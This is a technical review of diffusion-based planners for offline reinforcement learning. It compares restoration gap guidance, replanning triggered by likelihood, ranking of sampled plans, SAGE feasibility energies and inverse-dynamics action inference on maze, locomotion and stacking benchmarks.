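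For a full plan, the relevant noise level is $\sigma$ divided by half the distance between the alternatives. Suppose two routes through the large maze differ by 1 in each of 400 of the plan's 2,304 entries. The routes are then 20 apart, so noise of 6.4 corresponds to 0.64 in the table, and the model usually returns to the route it started from. The high noise level that Lee and colleagues chose is therefore reasonable for judging whole routes.

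Measuring the gap between a plan and its version rebuilt from strong noise is less suitable for detecting short faults. If a fault shifts 10 entries by 0.5 each, the plan is only 1.6 away from a faultless version. Rebuilding also changes many small details, such as the exact timing of each movement. If those changes typically add up to a distance of 10, the fault raises the gap only to about 10.1.

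### Guiding plans with a gap predictor

Computing the gap for every candidate is slow, and the gap only rates finished plans. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a gap predictor network, $\mathcal{G}_\psi$, to estimate the gap from a noisy plan. They generated 500,000 plans with Diffuser, computed their gaps, and trained the predictor on noised copies of the plans. Generating the plans took 30 to 50 hours on one GPU, and training took another 5 to 8 hours.

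During sampling, they subtract the predictor's gradient from the value gradient. In the notation used so far, the guidance term becomes

$$\omega\,\big(\nabla\mathcal{J}_\phi - \beta\,\nabla\mathcal{G}_\psi\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much predicted return the planner gives up for a smaller predicted gap. They call this restoration gap guidance. With exact sampling and an exact predictor, the target distribution would be $p(\tau)\exp(\omega(\mathcal{J}_\phi - \beta\,\text{gap}))$.

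The penalty raises the earlier threshold, $\ln K/\Delta$, at which wall crossings become as common as corridor plans. If crossings have a gap larger by $g$, the threshold becomes

$$\omega^* = \frac{\ln K}{\Delta - \beta g}$$

In the earlier maze, a penalty $\beta g$ of 0.5 doubles the threshold from 6.9 to 13.8, the same increase as making the diffusion model a thousand times less likely to generate crossings. If the penalty reaches 1, crossings never become as common as corridor plans, however strong the guidance. A reliable penalty is therefore very effective against value exploitation, but if it is unreliable, the sampler can exploit errors in the penalty network as well as in the value function.

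### Exploitation of the gap predictor

Gap guidance favours plans whose gap the predictor underestimates, just as value guidance favours plans with overestimated returns. The predictor learned from plans that Diffuser generates, and guidance can produce plans unlike those.

Lee and colleagues anticipated the problem and observed it in the large maze. With gap guidance alone, performance fell as the planning budget grew, which they attribute to adversarial plans. We would not expect more planning to hurt if the predictor were accurate and a small gap were a good measure of plan quality.

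Their remedy uses an attribution map $M$, which assigns each transition a share of the responsibility for the predicted gap. They penalise the map's total variation, meaning how sharply it changes from one transition to the next. The full guidance term is

$$\omega\,\big(\nabla\mathcal{J}_\phi - \beta\,\nabla\mathcal{G}_\psi - \lambda\,\nabla\|\nabla M\|\big)$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. They argue that a sequence of transitions, not a single one, gives a plan a high restoration gap, so a transition with an extreme attribution is probably an outlier. Their own maps fit this argument imperfectly. The highlighted transitions include wall crossings, abrupt turns and the movement that knocks over a tower, all of which can be brief.

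The regulariser helped, whatever its justification. All four positive values of $\lambda$ tested, from 0.5 to 5, beat $\lambda = 0$ in the large maze, though performance started to fall when $\lambda$ became too large. Three attribution methods scored between 142.7 and 143.9, so the choice of method barely mattered.

Exploitation of the gap predictor is easier to check than exploitation of a value function, because computing the real gap requires only the diffusion model. If the predicted gap of guided plans fell while their real gap stayed high, guidance would be exploiting the predictor. If both gaps fell while returns got worse, the gap itself would be a poor measure of plan quality. Lee and colleagues report returns for this experiment, but returns alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

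### Results in mazes and block stacking

The scores below come from Lee and colleagues. The maze results are averages over 1,000 episodes, and the goal is fixed except in the row marked "random goals".

| Task | Diffuser | With gap guidance | With gap guidance and regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 108.6 | 108.8 | 109.5 |
| Medium maze | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Large maze | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
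| Large maze, random goals | 141.2 | 148.3 | 150.9 |
| Free stacking | 53.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Stacking in a given order | 44.3 | 53.0 | 56.7 |

The gains are largest in the large maze, where walls make the most routes infeasible. The standard errors there are 2.0 or less, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Guiding with other measures improved Diffuser less in the same maze, from 123.5 to 126.9 with the rarity score, 127.0 with the discriminator, and 128.9 with the realism score.

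Diffuser uses no value function in the mazes or in free stacking, so the faults that gap guidance corrects there must come from the diffusion model itself. Gap guidance added 10.0 points in free stacking and 8.7 in ordered stacking, which does use a guide. The method therefore helps with baseline failures, but these experiments do not show how much it helps when strong value guidance causes the failures. Measuring that would require a sweep of $\omega$ with and without the gap predictor.

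Lee and colleagues also got a lower baseline for free stacking when they reran the official Diffuser code: 53.3, compared with the 58.7 that Janner and colleagues reported. Gap guidance gains 10.0 points over the rerun and 4.6 over the published score.

### Results in locomotion

Lee and colleagues report an average of 81.2 with gap guidance on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser. The regulariser adds only 0.4. They suggest that the shorter plans in these tasks make the gap predictor easier to train, so there is less error for the regulariser to correct.

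Their Diffuser scores differ from the ones that Lee and Choi list in 2025, which average 77.5, the figure that Janner and colleagues reported. The scores for gap guidance are identical in both comparisons, so the size of the gain depends on the baseline:

| Dataset | Diffuser, 2023 list | Diffuser, 2025 list | Gap guidance | Gain over 2023 list | Gain over 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 79.8 | 88.9 | 90.8 | +11.0 | +1.9 |
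| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.2 | 103.3 | 109.6 | +2.4 | +6.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.4 | 106.9 | 107.8 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 44.2 | 42.8 | 44.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 58.5 | 74.3 | 82.5 | +24.0 | +8.2 |
| Walker, medium | 79.7 | 79.6 | 81.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 42.2 | 37.7 | 41.0 | −1.2 | +3.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 96.8 | 93.6 | 95.2 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
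| Walker, medium-replay | 61.2 | 70.6 | 78.3 | +17.1 | +7.7 |
| Average | 75.3 | 77.5 | 81.2 | +5.9 | +3.7 |

Compared with the 2023 list, three datasets account for almost all of the gain, and four get slightly worse. Compared with the 2025 list, every dataset improves, but the average gain shrinks to 3.7 points. On the medium hopper dataset, two-thirds of the apparent improvement disappears.

Part of the remaining gain may come from tuning. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues chose $\omega$ from two values and $\beta$ from three by running 15 episodes per setting in the environment. Retuning ordinary value guidance in the same way might have improved Diffuser too.

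### Later comparisons

Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) note in *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* that the restoration gap has the drawback of requiring an extra trained predictor. Their method merges current and past plans into a tree, combining nearly identical states, and acts on the next state with the greatest accumulated weight, so a rare faulty plan has little influence. It requires no training, but it cannot help if most of the plans share a fault.

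In the scores that Lee and Choi list, the tree performs about as well as gap guidance. It averages 126.2 on the three fixed-goal mazes and 81.3 on locomotion, compared with 125.3 and 81.2 for gap guidance. Combining many plans did about as well as detecting bad ones, at least on these benchmarks.

On AntMaze, gap guidance remained far from solving the tasks. Lee and Choi report an average score of 18.2, compared with 13.3 for Diffuser. Gap guidance raised the score from 2.0 to 25.3 on the medium maze with varied starts and goals, but lowered it from 27.3 to 17.3 on the large one.

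They also found that gap guidance only partly reduced wall crossings, less than their own projection method did, and that the remaining plans clustered around fewer paths. A penalty on untypical plans should produce this clustering, since it suppresses rare feasible routes along with infeasible ones. The evidence for the clustering is a plot of 100 plans for a single start and goal.

### Likelihood as a signal to replan

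The diffusion model can also check a plan during execution. Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models*, use its likelihood estimate to decide when to replace a plan. Their planner generates states only and infers the actions with an inverse-dynamics model. After each action, it does the following:

1. Replace the planned state with the state that the system really reached.
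2. Add a small amount of noise to the whole plan, at each of several low noise levels.
3. At each level, compare the model's next denoising step with the step that would lead back to the plan, and average the differences.
4. Keep the plan if the average is low, repair it if the average is higher, and generate a new one from scratch if it is higher still.

The difference in step 3 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. When the two Gaussians have the same covariance, it is proportional to the squared error of the noise prediction, which the model minimises in training. A large value means that the plan fits the model poorly. The published algorithm replans when the divergence is *below* a threshold, which appears to be a misprint, because the listed thresholds (0.5 for a repair and 0.7 for a new plan) make sense only if larger values are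 worse.

Zhou and colleagues found that low noise works best, whereas the restoration gap uses a noise level of 0.9. In a maze, with 256 noise levels, the divergence clearly separated feasible from infeasible plans at level 15. At level 30 its values were similar for both, and at level 60 it stayed low throughout and failed to detect infeasible plans.

Much of the difference comes from their measure. If the model's estimate of the clean plan is wrong by some distance, its noise prediction is wrong by that distance divided by $\sigma$. Under a cosine schedule, $\sigma$ is about 0.1 at level 15 and 0.4 at level 60, so the same jump produces a noise-prediction error about four times as large at level 15. The restoration gap measures distance in the plan itself, without dividing by $\sigma$, so it doesn't have this bias toward low noise.

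The two tests also apply to different faults. Zhou and colleagues insert the real state into the plan, so a ball stopped by a wall creates a sudden break between where it is and where the plan puts it next. Low noise suits a short break like this. The real state also supplies information that the restoration gap lacks, so even a diffusion model that assigns high probability to the original plan through the wall may assign low probability to the broken one. But the warning comes only after the ball has hit the wall, which is too late if the mistake is irreversible.

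Repairing a plan means adding moderate noise to the remaining part and denoising it again. In the large maze with random goals, repairs with 40 denoising steps scored 160.9. Repairs with 80 steps scored 195.4, nearly as high as the 197.7 from the full 256 steps. One badly flawed plan still crossed a wall after an 80-step repair, and only replanning from scratch avoided the wall.

Zhou and colleagues raised the average on the three fixed-goal mazes from 119.5 for Diffuser to 159.4. They claim a 38% gain over Diffuser, but that number matches the 38-point rise on the random-goal mazes, from 129.4 to 167.5, which is a 29% gain. Diffuser executes a fixed plan in these tests, so the gain includes the benefit of replanning at all.

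A fairer comparison on the hopper medium-expert dataset gave every method the same number of denoising steps. Replanning based on likelihood beat both replanning at fixed intervals and replanning whenever the real state drifted too far from the planned one. Replanning more often does not always help. In the large maze, Diffuser's return rose as the interval between plans fell from 250 steps to 100, but dropped as the interval fell further to 1, because constant switching between plans prevented steady progress.

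Zhou and colleagues report that their signal missed some planning failures, and they recommend combining it with other indicators. They also warn that the method may miss bad plans when the diffusion model represents the task poorly. The restoration gap has the same weakness, since both tests use the model that generated the plan.

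## Does choosing among sampled plans avoid the exploitation?

Generate-and-rank samples many unguided plans and executes the one with the highest predicted value. It never pushes a plan along a false gradient, but it still selects by predicted value, so it favors plans that the value function overestimates.

### Ranking compared with guidance

Lu and colleagues compared the methods by changing only how their planner, Diffusion Veteran, uses predicted values. Besides the mazes, they tested Kitchen, where a simulated robot arm operates several fixtures one after another, and Adroit, where a simulated hand does tasks such as hammering a nail. The table gives average scores. In the first three rows, each method uses the spacing between planned states that worked best for it.

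| Tasks | Ranking | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | No guidance or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 64.5 |
| AntMaze | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Maze2D | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 58.8 |
| Adroit | 69.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 |

Ranking beat classifier guidance, which Diffuser uses, on all four. The Maze2D result is informative because this planner is given only the current state and relies on predicted value to find the goal, whereas Janner and colleagues gave Diffuser the goal directly.

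Ranking also had less tuning, because it has no guidance scale or target return to adjust. Lu and colleagues searched for the best guidance scale on each task, between 0.001 and 10 for classifier guidance, and tuned both the scale and the target return for classifier-free guidance. Ranking requires more computation, because the planner samples up to 50 plans for every decision. Lu and colleagues didn't test guided sampling followed by ranking, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from avoiding guidance and how much from having more plans to choose from.

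Lu and colleagues suggest that ranking works best when the dataset already contains many near-optimal trajectories, since the planner then only has to find one. Most Kitchen data are poor, and classifier-free guidance did better there. The Adroit results support this only weakly. On the four expert datasets, ranking averaged 115.4 against 111.7 for classifier-free guidance, but the hammer task accounts for the whole difference.

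Ranking can also do harm. In AntMaze, the result depended heavily on how many time steps separate one planned state from the next:

| Steps between planned states | Ranking | Classifier guidance | No guidance or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 29.6 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| 15 | 79.4 | 43.7 | 35.1 |
| 25 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 68.3 |

At a spacing of 5, the plan with the highest predicted value did worse on average than a plan taken without any ranking. On one of the large mazes, the scores were 2.6 with ranking and 16.8 without. Noise in the value predictions would not explain this result on its own. The value function must have given its highest values to plans that were worse than typical, although the returns alone don't show whether those plans were infeasible or just bad.

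### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose each candidate's predicted return is its real return plus an error, and that both vary across candidates as independent Gaussians with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_e$. The largest of 50 draws from a standard Gaussian is 2.25 on average. The winner's advantage over an average candidate is therefore

$$\text{predicted: } 2.25\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{real: } 2.25\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

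If the real returns and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the selected plan scores 3.2 above average, but its real return is only 1.6 above average. Half of its apparent advantage is error. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2 instead, the apparent advantage grows to 5.0 and the real one shrinks to 1.0.

Selection still helps in this example, and more candidates always help more, because even a noisy high prediction is evidence of a high return. Ranking becomes harmful when the prediction errors are concentrated on a particular kind of bad plan.

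Infeasible plans may be such a kind. If 5% of candidates are infeasible, a batch of 50 has a $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, chance of containing at least one. A rate of 5% is realistic for Diffuser, because Feng and colleagues show a maze example in which 5 of 64 sampled plans had impossible transitions such as wall crossings. At that rate, 98% of batches would contain at least one infeasible plan.

How often ranking selects an infeasible plan depends on the value function. If the value function scores infeasible plans like any others, one is selected 5% of the time, and ranking doesn't change the problem. If it overrates them by one standard deviation of the predictions, the rate rises to about 27%, and at two standard deviations it is about 62%. If it rates them above every feasible plan, an infeasible plan is selected from every batch that contains one, which is 92% of batches.

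### How much exploitation ranking allows

Ranking can favour a bad plan only up to a limit. For $N$ candidates, the density of the winner is

$$p_N(\tau) = N\,p(\tau)\,F(\tau)^{N-1}$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of unguided plans with a lower predicted return than $\tau$. Since $F$ is at most 1, ranking can make a plan at most $N$ times as likely as the diffusion model makes it. Guidance multiplies the odds by $e^{\omega\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in predicted return, so its effect grows exponentially with the error.

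In the three-route maze from earlier, the value network wrongly scores the rare wall crossings highest, giving them 2 and the fast corridor 1.

| Candidates | Slow | Fast | Through the wall | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |

Real return rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows, as it does with the guidance scale, but it peaks at 0.95, compared with 0.62 for guidance. The range of good settings is also wider. Guidance gives its best result at $\omega = 3.4$ and reaches 50% crossings at $\omega = 4.7$. Ranking gives its best result at about 45 candidates and reaches the same crossing rate at about 15 times that number.

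Ranking uses only the order of the predictions, so the size of an error doesn't matter if the order stays the same. If the network predicted a return of 20 for crossings, the table would be unchanged, but 95% of guided plans would cross the wall at $\omega = 0.5$. If it instead predicted a return only 0.01 higher for crossings than for the fast corridor, the error would barely affect guidance, but ranking would still choose a crossing whenever one was sampled.

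Ranking is more robust than guidance in practice. In the earlier example with one Gaussian cloud of plans, the best of 50 plans is about 2.25 standard deviations faster than average, and its mismatch between position and velocity shifts by only 0.11 standard deviations. Exact guidance at $\omega = 2.25$ gives the same two shifts. But real guided samplers are inexact and drift into regions where the score is unreliable, whereas every plan in a ranked batch comes from ordinary denoising. Ranking is also hard to overdo, because reaching ten standard deviations, which guidance does at $\omega = 10$, would take about $10^{23}$ candidates.

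The same limit applies to ranking. If good plans are rare in the data, as in Kitchen, a batch of 50 may not contain one.

### Guiding first and ranking afterwards

Many planners guide a batch of plans and then rank them. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the same value network for guidance and ranking. At each new time step, its planner keeps the best-scoring plans, copies them and refines the copies with a few more denoising steps.

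Using the same value network to guide and rank plans compounds its errors. In the three-route maze, 3% of plans guided at $\omega = 2$ go through the wall. The top-ranked of 50 unguided plans crosses the wall 5% of the time, but the top-ranked of 50 plans guided at $\omega = 2$ crosses it 81% of the time. Copying the top-ranked plans could make this worse, since an overrated plan can be carried over from one time step to the next.

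*Diffusion-DICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also guides and then selects, but it is designed to keep value errors out of the guidance. It generates single actions instead of whole plans. It learns a weight $w(s,a)$ that estimates how much more often a better policy would choose action $a$ in state $s$ than the data-collecting policy did. The guidance is the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[w(s,a^0)\,|\,a^i]$, where $a^0$ is the clean action and $a^i$ the noisy one. This is the exact intermediate guidance derived earlier, with $w$ in place of $e^{\omega\mathcal{J}}$.

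The contrastive method of Lu, Chen and colleagues needs several actions for each recorded state to train its guide. A dataset of continuous actions usually holds one, so, as *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out, the training probably has to evaluate actions outside the data, whose estimated values tend to be too high. Diffusion-DICE instead trains its guide only on recorded actions. It then samples several guided actions and executes the one with the highest learned value.

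In a toy example from Mao and colleagues, Diffusion-DICE finds the best actions, while earlier diffusion-based methods miss them because they exploit errors in the value function. One example can show that this failure is possible but not how common it is. The argument for the method is still sound in principle. If guidance has already moved the batch toward good actions, a few candidates are enough, and a small batch is less likely to contain a badly overrated one. If 5% of candidates are faulty, a batch of 5 contains a faulty one 23% of the time, compared with 92% for a batch of 50. This advantage disappears if guidance raises the fault rate.

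According to *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learned weight corrects only the choice of action in each state. Mao and colleagues had stated that it corrects the overall distribution of states and actions. The sampling procedure remains valid because it needs only the correction to action choice. *DiDrive* (2026), a driving system, still uses the same sequence of in-sample guidance followed by selection to limit overestimated values.

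### Voting instead of ranking

The Trajectory Aggregation Tree chooses among sampled plans without using the value function. It merges similar plans and acts on the next state with the most weight. Two states count as similar if the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1, and states further into a plan can receive less weight because they are predicted less reliably.

Voting can't exploit value errors, but it also misses rare good plans. In the three-route maze, 90% of unguided plans follow the slow corridor, so a vote would almost always choose it. Voting works much better after moderate guidance. At $\omega = 3.4$, 62% of plans take the fast corridor and 19% cross the wall, so a vote among many plans would almost always choose the fast corridor. But at $\omega = 6$, 80% of plans cross the wall, and the vote would choose one of those.

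Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing a faulty state falls toward zero as the number of plans grows. Their proof assumes that faults occur independently and that fewer than half of the plans are faulty, but strong guidance violates the second assumption. The proof also treats the feasible plans as a single group. If they split among many different next states, the method could choose a smaller group of similar faulty plans.

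Adding the tree to Diffuser raised the average score on three block-stacking tasks from 51.4 to 60.2. In locomotion, adding it to restoration gap guidance raised the average from 81.2 to 84.0, which suggests that the two methods catch partly different faults.

### SAGE: a separate score for feasibility

*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (SAGE) keeps generate-and-rank but adds a second check. SAGE trains two networks on the recordings to test whether the start of a plan follows the recorded dynamics. It doesn't need rewards, a simulator or retraining of the planner.

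The first network is an encoder that turns each state into a list of 256 numbers. In training, it receives 16 consecutive states with some entries blanked out, and a helper network uses its output to predict the encodings of states up to five steps later. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target encodings. Predicting encodings instead of raw states lets the network drop unpredictable detail, but it also allows a useless solution in which every state gets the same encoding. Two penalties prevent this by making the encoding's entries vary across states and keeping them from duplicating one another.

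The second network, the action-conditioned latent predictor $f_\eta$, takes the encoding $z_t$ of a state and an action $a_t$, and predicts the encoding of the next state. Its training loss covers single steps and sequences of four steps. Early in training, the predictor tended to ignore the action, because the next state often resembles the current one. The researchers therefore added a penalty that applies whenever predictions stay accurate after the actions are swapped with those of other trajectories. The penalty fell to zero within the first ten training steps.

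For each candidate plan, SAGE computes an energy, the average prediction error over the first $K$ transitions:

$$E(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|f_\eta(z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) - z_{t+k+1}\big\|_1$$

The bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute differences. At each decision, the planner does the following:

1. Sample 50 unguided plans, made of states only.
2. Use an inverse-dynamics model to infer the actions for the first 10 transitions of each plan.
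3. Compute the energies and discard the 10 plans with the highest.
4. Among the remaining 40, choose the plan with the highest $\mathcal{J}_\phi(\tau) - \lambda E(\tau)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$, and execute its first action.

The energy is a learned version of the dynamics error, with a network in place of the simulator. Limiting it to 10 transitions keeps a single jump from being averaged out, but SAGE then can't reject a wall crossing 20 steps ahead until it comes within 10 steps. Until then, the false shortcut can still raise the plan's predicted return and draw the agent toward the wall.

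The filter is deliberately mild. Discarding 10 of 50 sound plans lowers the expected advantage of the best remaining one by only about 4%. If the energy ranked plans perfectly, an infeasible plan could survive the filter only in a batch with more than 10 of them. When 5% of sampled plans are infeasible, about 3 in every 100,000 batches have that many, but when 25% are infeasible, 74% of batches do. In those batches, the small penalty in step 4 is the only remaining protection.

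### Does the energy measure feasibility?

The researchers tested the energy on recorded trajectories in which they had shuffled the actions within a short window. The energy rose sharply inside the window and stayed normal outside it. They measured this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted step has a higher energy than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.98 in locomotion and Kitchen, 0.99 in Maze2D and 0.94 in AntMaze.

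A second test compared how well SAGE and simpler models distinguish real transitions from ones with swapped actions. SAGE averaged 0.98, while a linear model and a small neural network that predict the next state directly both averaged 0.88. In Maze2D the linear model did almost as well as SAGE (0.991 against 0.993) because a ball's motion is simple. The largest gap was in Kitchen, where the small neural network reached only 0.65.

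Shuffling actions leaves the states unchanged, so the corrupted trajectories have mismatched states and actions but are still feasible. In a planner that generates only states, the faults that matter most are wall crossings and teleporting arms. The paper also reports higher energies for trajectories with corrupted states, but the figures above come from the easier case of wrong actions.

More direct evidence comes from a stress test in Maze2D with 500 candidates instead of 50. Ranking by value alone chose plans that crossed walls or left the maze, and adding the energy suppressed these plans while keeping a variety of routes. The maze calculation predicts this behaviour for large batches. The evidence is a plot of 100 plans, with no count of crossings.

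### Benchmark results

SAGE's base planner follows the design of Diffusion Veteran. The table gives both that planner's published scores and the scores from the researchers' rerun. The scores for gap guidance and for LoMAP, Lee and Choi's projection method, come from earlier work.

| Tasks | Gap guidance | LoMAP | Diffusion Veteran, published | Diffusion Veteran, rerun | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
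| Locomotion | 81.2 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Kitchen | – | – | 83.8 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| AntMaze | 18.2 | 34.2 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Maze2D | 125.3 | 136.3 | 163.6 | 161.6 | 163.1 |

The SAGE paper lists 135.5 for gap guidance on Maze2D, but its large-maze figure of 148.3 is the score Lee and colleagues reported for random goals. The table instead uses their average for fixed goals. The LoMAP figure may have the same problem.

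SAGE has the highest scores among the correction methods, but most of its lead comes from its base planner. It corrects Diffusion Veteran, while gap guidance and LoMAP correct Diffuser, which is weaker, especially in AntMaze. In locomotion, gap guidance improves on its base planner by 3.7 points, LoMAP by 5.3 and SAGE by 1.5. These gains don't rank the methods either, because a stronger planner leaves less to correct. A fair ranking would require applying all three to the same planner.

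The fairest comparison is between SAGE and the rerun, because both use the same code. SAGE scored an average of 2.1 points higher across all 18 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 2.8, but its gain in Maze2D was not statistically significant. These intervals reflect variation between 500 test episodes per task, not between separately trained networks. Scores can also change when a method is rerun. Against the published scores, SAGE's gain in Kitchen shrinks from 3.8 to 1.8 points, and SAGE falls slightly behind in Maze2D.

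Tuning is unlikely to explain the gains, because the researchers chose $K$, $\lambda$ and the share of plans to keep from the recordings alone, before measuring any returns, and used the same values for every task. Using windows of 20 or more transitions, discarding too many plans or giving the energy too much weight could still lower returns. The extra test added about 7% to the time per decision.

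The benchmark returns don't measure how often ranking alone chose an infeasible plan or how often SAGE prevented it. SAGE also doesn't correct value errors among feasible plans. The plan in the earlier example that drives into a dead end follows the dynamics at every step, so it would have low energy and SAGE would still choose it.

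## Can an inverse-dynamics model repair an infeasible plan?

An inverse-dynamics model can correct a plan's actions but not its states, so it cannot repair an infeasible plan. It still returns an action for such a plan, so the problem may go unnoticed until the system fails to reach the planned state.

### Decision Diffuser

SAGE and Diffusion Veteran both generate states and infer the actions afterwards. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, introduced an earlier planner of this type, Decision Diffuser. They leave actions out of the diffusion model because actions are often discrete, while diffusion adds continuous noise, and because sequences of joint torques change quickly and are hard to predict. At each time step, the planner does the following:

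1. Fix up to 20 recently observed states, including the current one, at the start of the plan.
2. Generate the future states in 100 denoising steps, using classifier-free guidance toward a high return.
3. Pass the current state and the next planned state to the inverse-dynamics model, $a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})$.
4. Execute $a_t$, observe the new state and plan again.

The inverse model is a small network that trains on single recorded transitions, without rewards. Its loss is the squared difference between the recorded and predicted actions.

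To test this design, Ajay and colleagues built a second planner that uses the same form of guidance but generates states and actions together. The table compares the two planners on the three hopper datasets.

| Hopper dataset | States and actions together | States only, actions inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 111.3 | 111.8 |
| Medium | 66.3 | 79.3 |
| Medium-replay | 76.5 | 100 |

A second experiment supports their explanation that torques are the difficulty. A simulated gripper had to push a cube to a target, controlled through either changes in its position, which vary smoothly, or joint torques, which do not. With position control, joint generation succeeded 87.3% of the time and inferred actions 87.8%. With torque control, joint generation fell to 71.8%, while inferred actions fell only to 84.7%.

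These scores don't show whether inferring actions helped by removing mismatches, by improving the planned states, or both. In the quadcopter test by Bouvier and colleagues, the model that generated only states also had a slightly smaller statewise error.

Decision Diffuser's block-stacking results show that a planner can still fail often when its plans contain no actions. A feedback controller steers the arm toward each planned state. Decision Diffuser stacked blocks in a given order 58.0% of the time, compared with 45.6% for Diffuser. Mismatched actions in the plan cannot explain its failures in the other 42% of attempts, which must come from the planned states or the controller.

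### A point mass

A point mass moves along a line with position $x$ and velocity $v$, and an action $a$ between −1 and 1 accelerates it:

$$x' = x + 0.1v, \qquad v' = v + 0.1a$$

It starts at rest at $x = 0$, so its position cannot change in the first step. Its velocity can change by at most 0.1. The reachable set therefore contains only the states $(0, v')$ with $v'$ between −0.1 and 0.1.

Suppose a plan gives the next state as $(0, 0.05)$ but lists the action −0.5, which would send the mass the wrong way. The exact inverse model computes $a = (v' - v)/0.1 = 0.5$, which moves the mass to the planned state. The table also includes two plans that no action can carry out.

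| Planned next state | Inferred action | State reached | Distance from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.05) | 0.5 | (0, 0.05) | 0 |
| (0, 0.3) | 3, cut to the limit of 1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

In the last plan, the mass jumps half a unit and is at rest again after one step. Moving that far takes 15 steps, even with full acceleration followed by full braking. The formula returns 0 because the planned velocity hasn't changed, so the mass stays where it is.

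A learned inverse model may return something else. In every recorded transition, $x' - x - 0.1v$ equals zero, so the model

$$a = 10(v' - v) + c\,(x' - x - 0.1v)$$

fits the recordings perfectly for any value of $c$. For the jump, it gives $a = 0.5c$. With $c = 2$ the mass accelerates forward as hard as it can, and with $c = -2$ it accelerates backward. Nothing in the training data favours one of these answers over another.

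Ajay and colleagues assume that consecutive planned states come from the same distribution as the recordings, and say that the inverse model can otherwise make wrong predictions. Strong guidance makes this assumption less likely to hold.

An and Zhou make the condition explicit by writing the inverse model as a probability distribution. For a current state $s$ and a planned next state $g$, Bayes' rule gives

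$$p_I(a|s,g) = \frac{P(g|s,a)\,p_B(a|s)}{P(g|s)}$$

Here $p_B(a|s)$ is how often the recorded behaviour chose action $a$ in state $s$, $P(g|s,a)$ is the likelihood that this action leads to $g$, and $P(g|s)$ is that likelihood averaged over the recorded behaviour's actions. The formula requires $P(g|s)$ to be above zero. For the jump, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so there is no correct distribution for a network to learn. The same is true of a possible transition that the recorded behaviour never makes, although a suitable action exists and the network might still find it.

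### Executing the inferred actions as a test

The mismatch between the state reached and the state planned is easy to measure if a simulator is available. Liang, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptDiffuser*, use it to filter generated plans before training on them. Their method improves a diffusion planner in rounds:

1. Generate plans with the current model, guided by the task's reward.
2. Discard the planned actions and infer new ones from the planned states.
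3. Apply the new actions one after another with the transition function $\mathcal{T}$, which gives a revised sequence of states.
4. Drop the plan if the revised states are too far from the planned ones.
5. Recompute the reward along the revised states and keep the plan only if it scores well.
6. Fine-tune the diffusion model on the original data and the surviving plans.

The point mass's jump would fail at step 4 whatever action the inverse model returned, because every action leaves the mass at least 0.5 from the planned state. A plan that drives into a dead end passes this dynamics check, but step 5 catches it because its recomputed reward is low, even if a value function gave it a high value. If $\mathcal{T}$ is accurate and the reward function is known, the filter therefore removes plans that exploit value errors as well as infeasible ones, but an offline planner may have neither an accurate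 $\mathcal{T}$ nor a known reward function.

Bouvier and colleagues object that AdaptDiffuser's learned inverse model may differ from the true one and so allow infeasible trajectories. How serious this is depends on $\mathcal{T}$. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the real system or an exact simulator, and the actions stay within their limits, the revised trajectory is feasible even if the inverse model is poor. Wrong actions then make the revised states drift from the plan, so the filter drops more plans than it should. If $\mathcal{T}$ is a learned network, it may share the planner's errors. For example, if it predicts that a ball can go through a thin wall, a plan that crosses the wall would pass the filter.

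The objection also applies at test time, when AdaptDiffuser samples guided plans as Diffuser does. It filters its training data but has no filter to reject infeasible plans at this stage.

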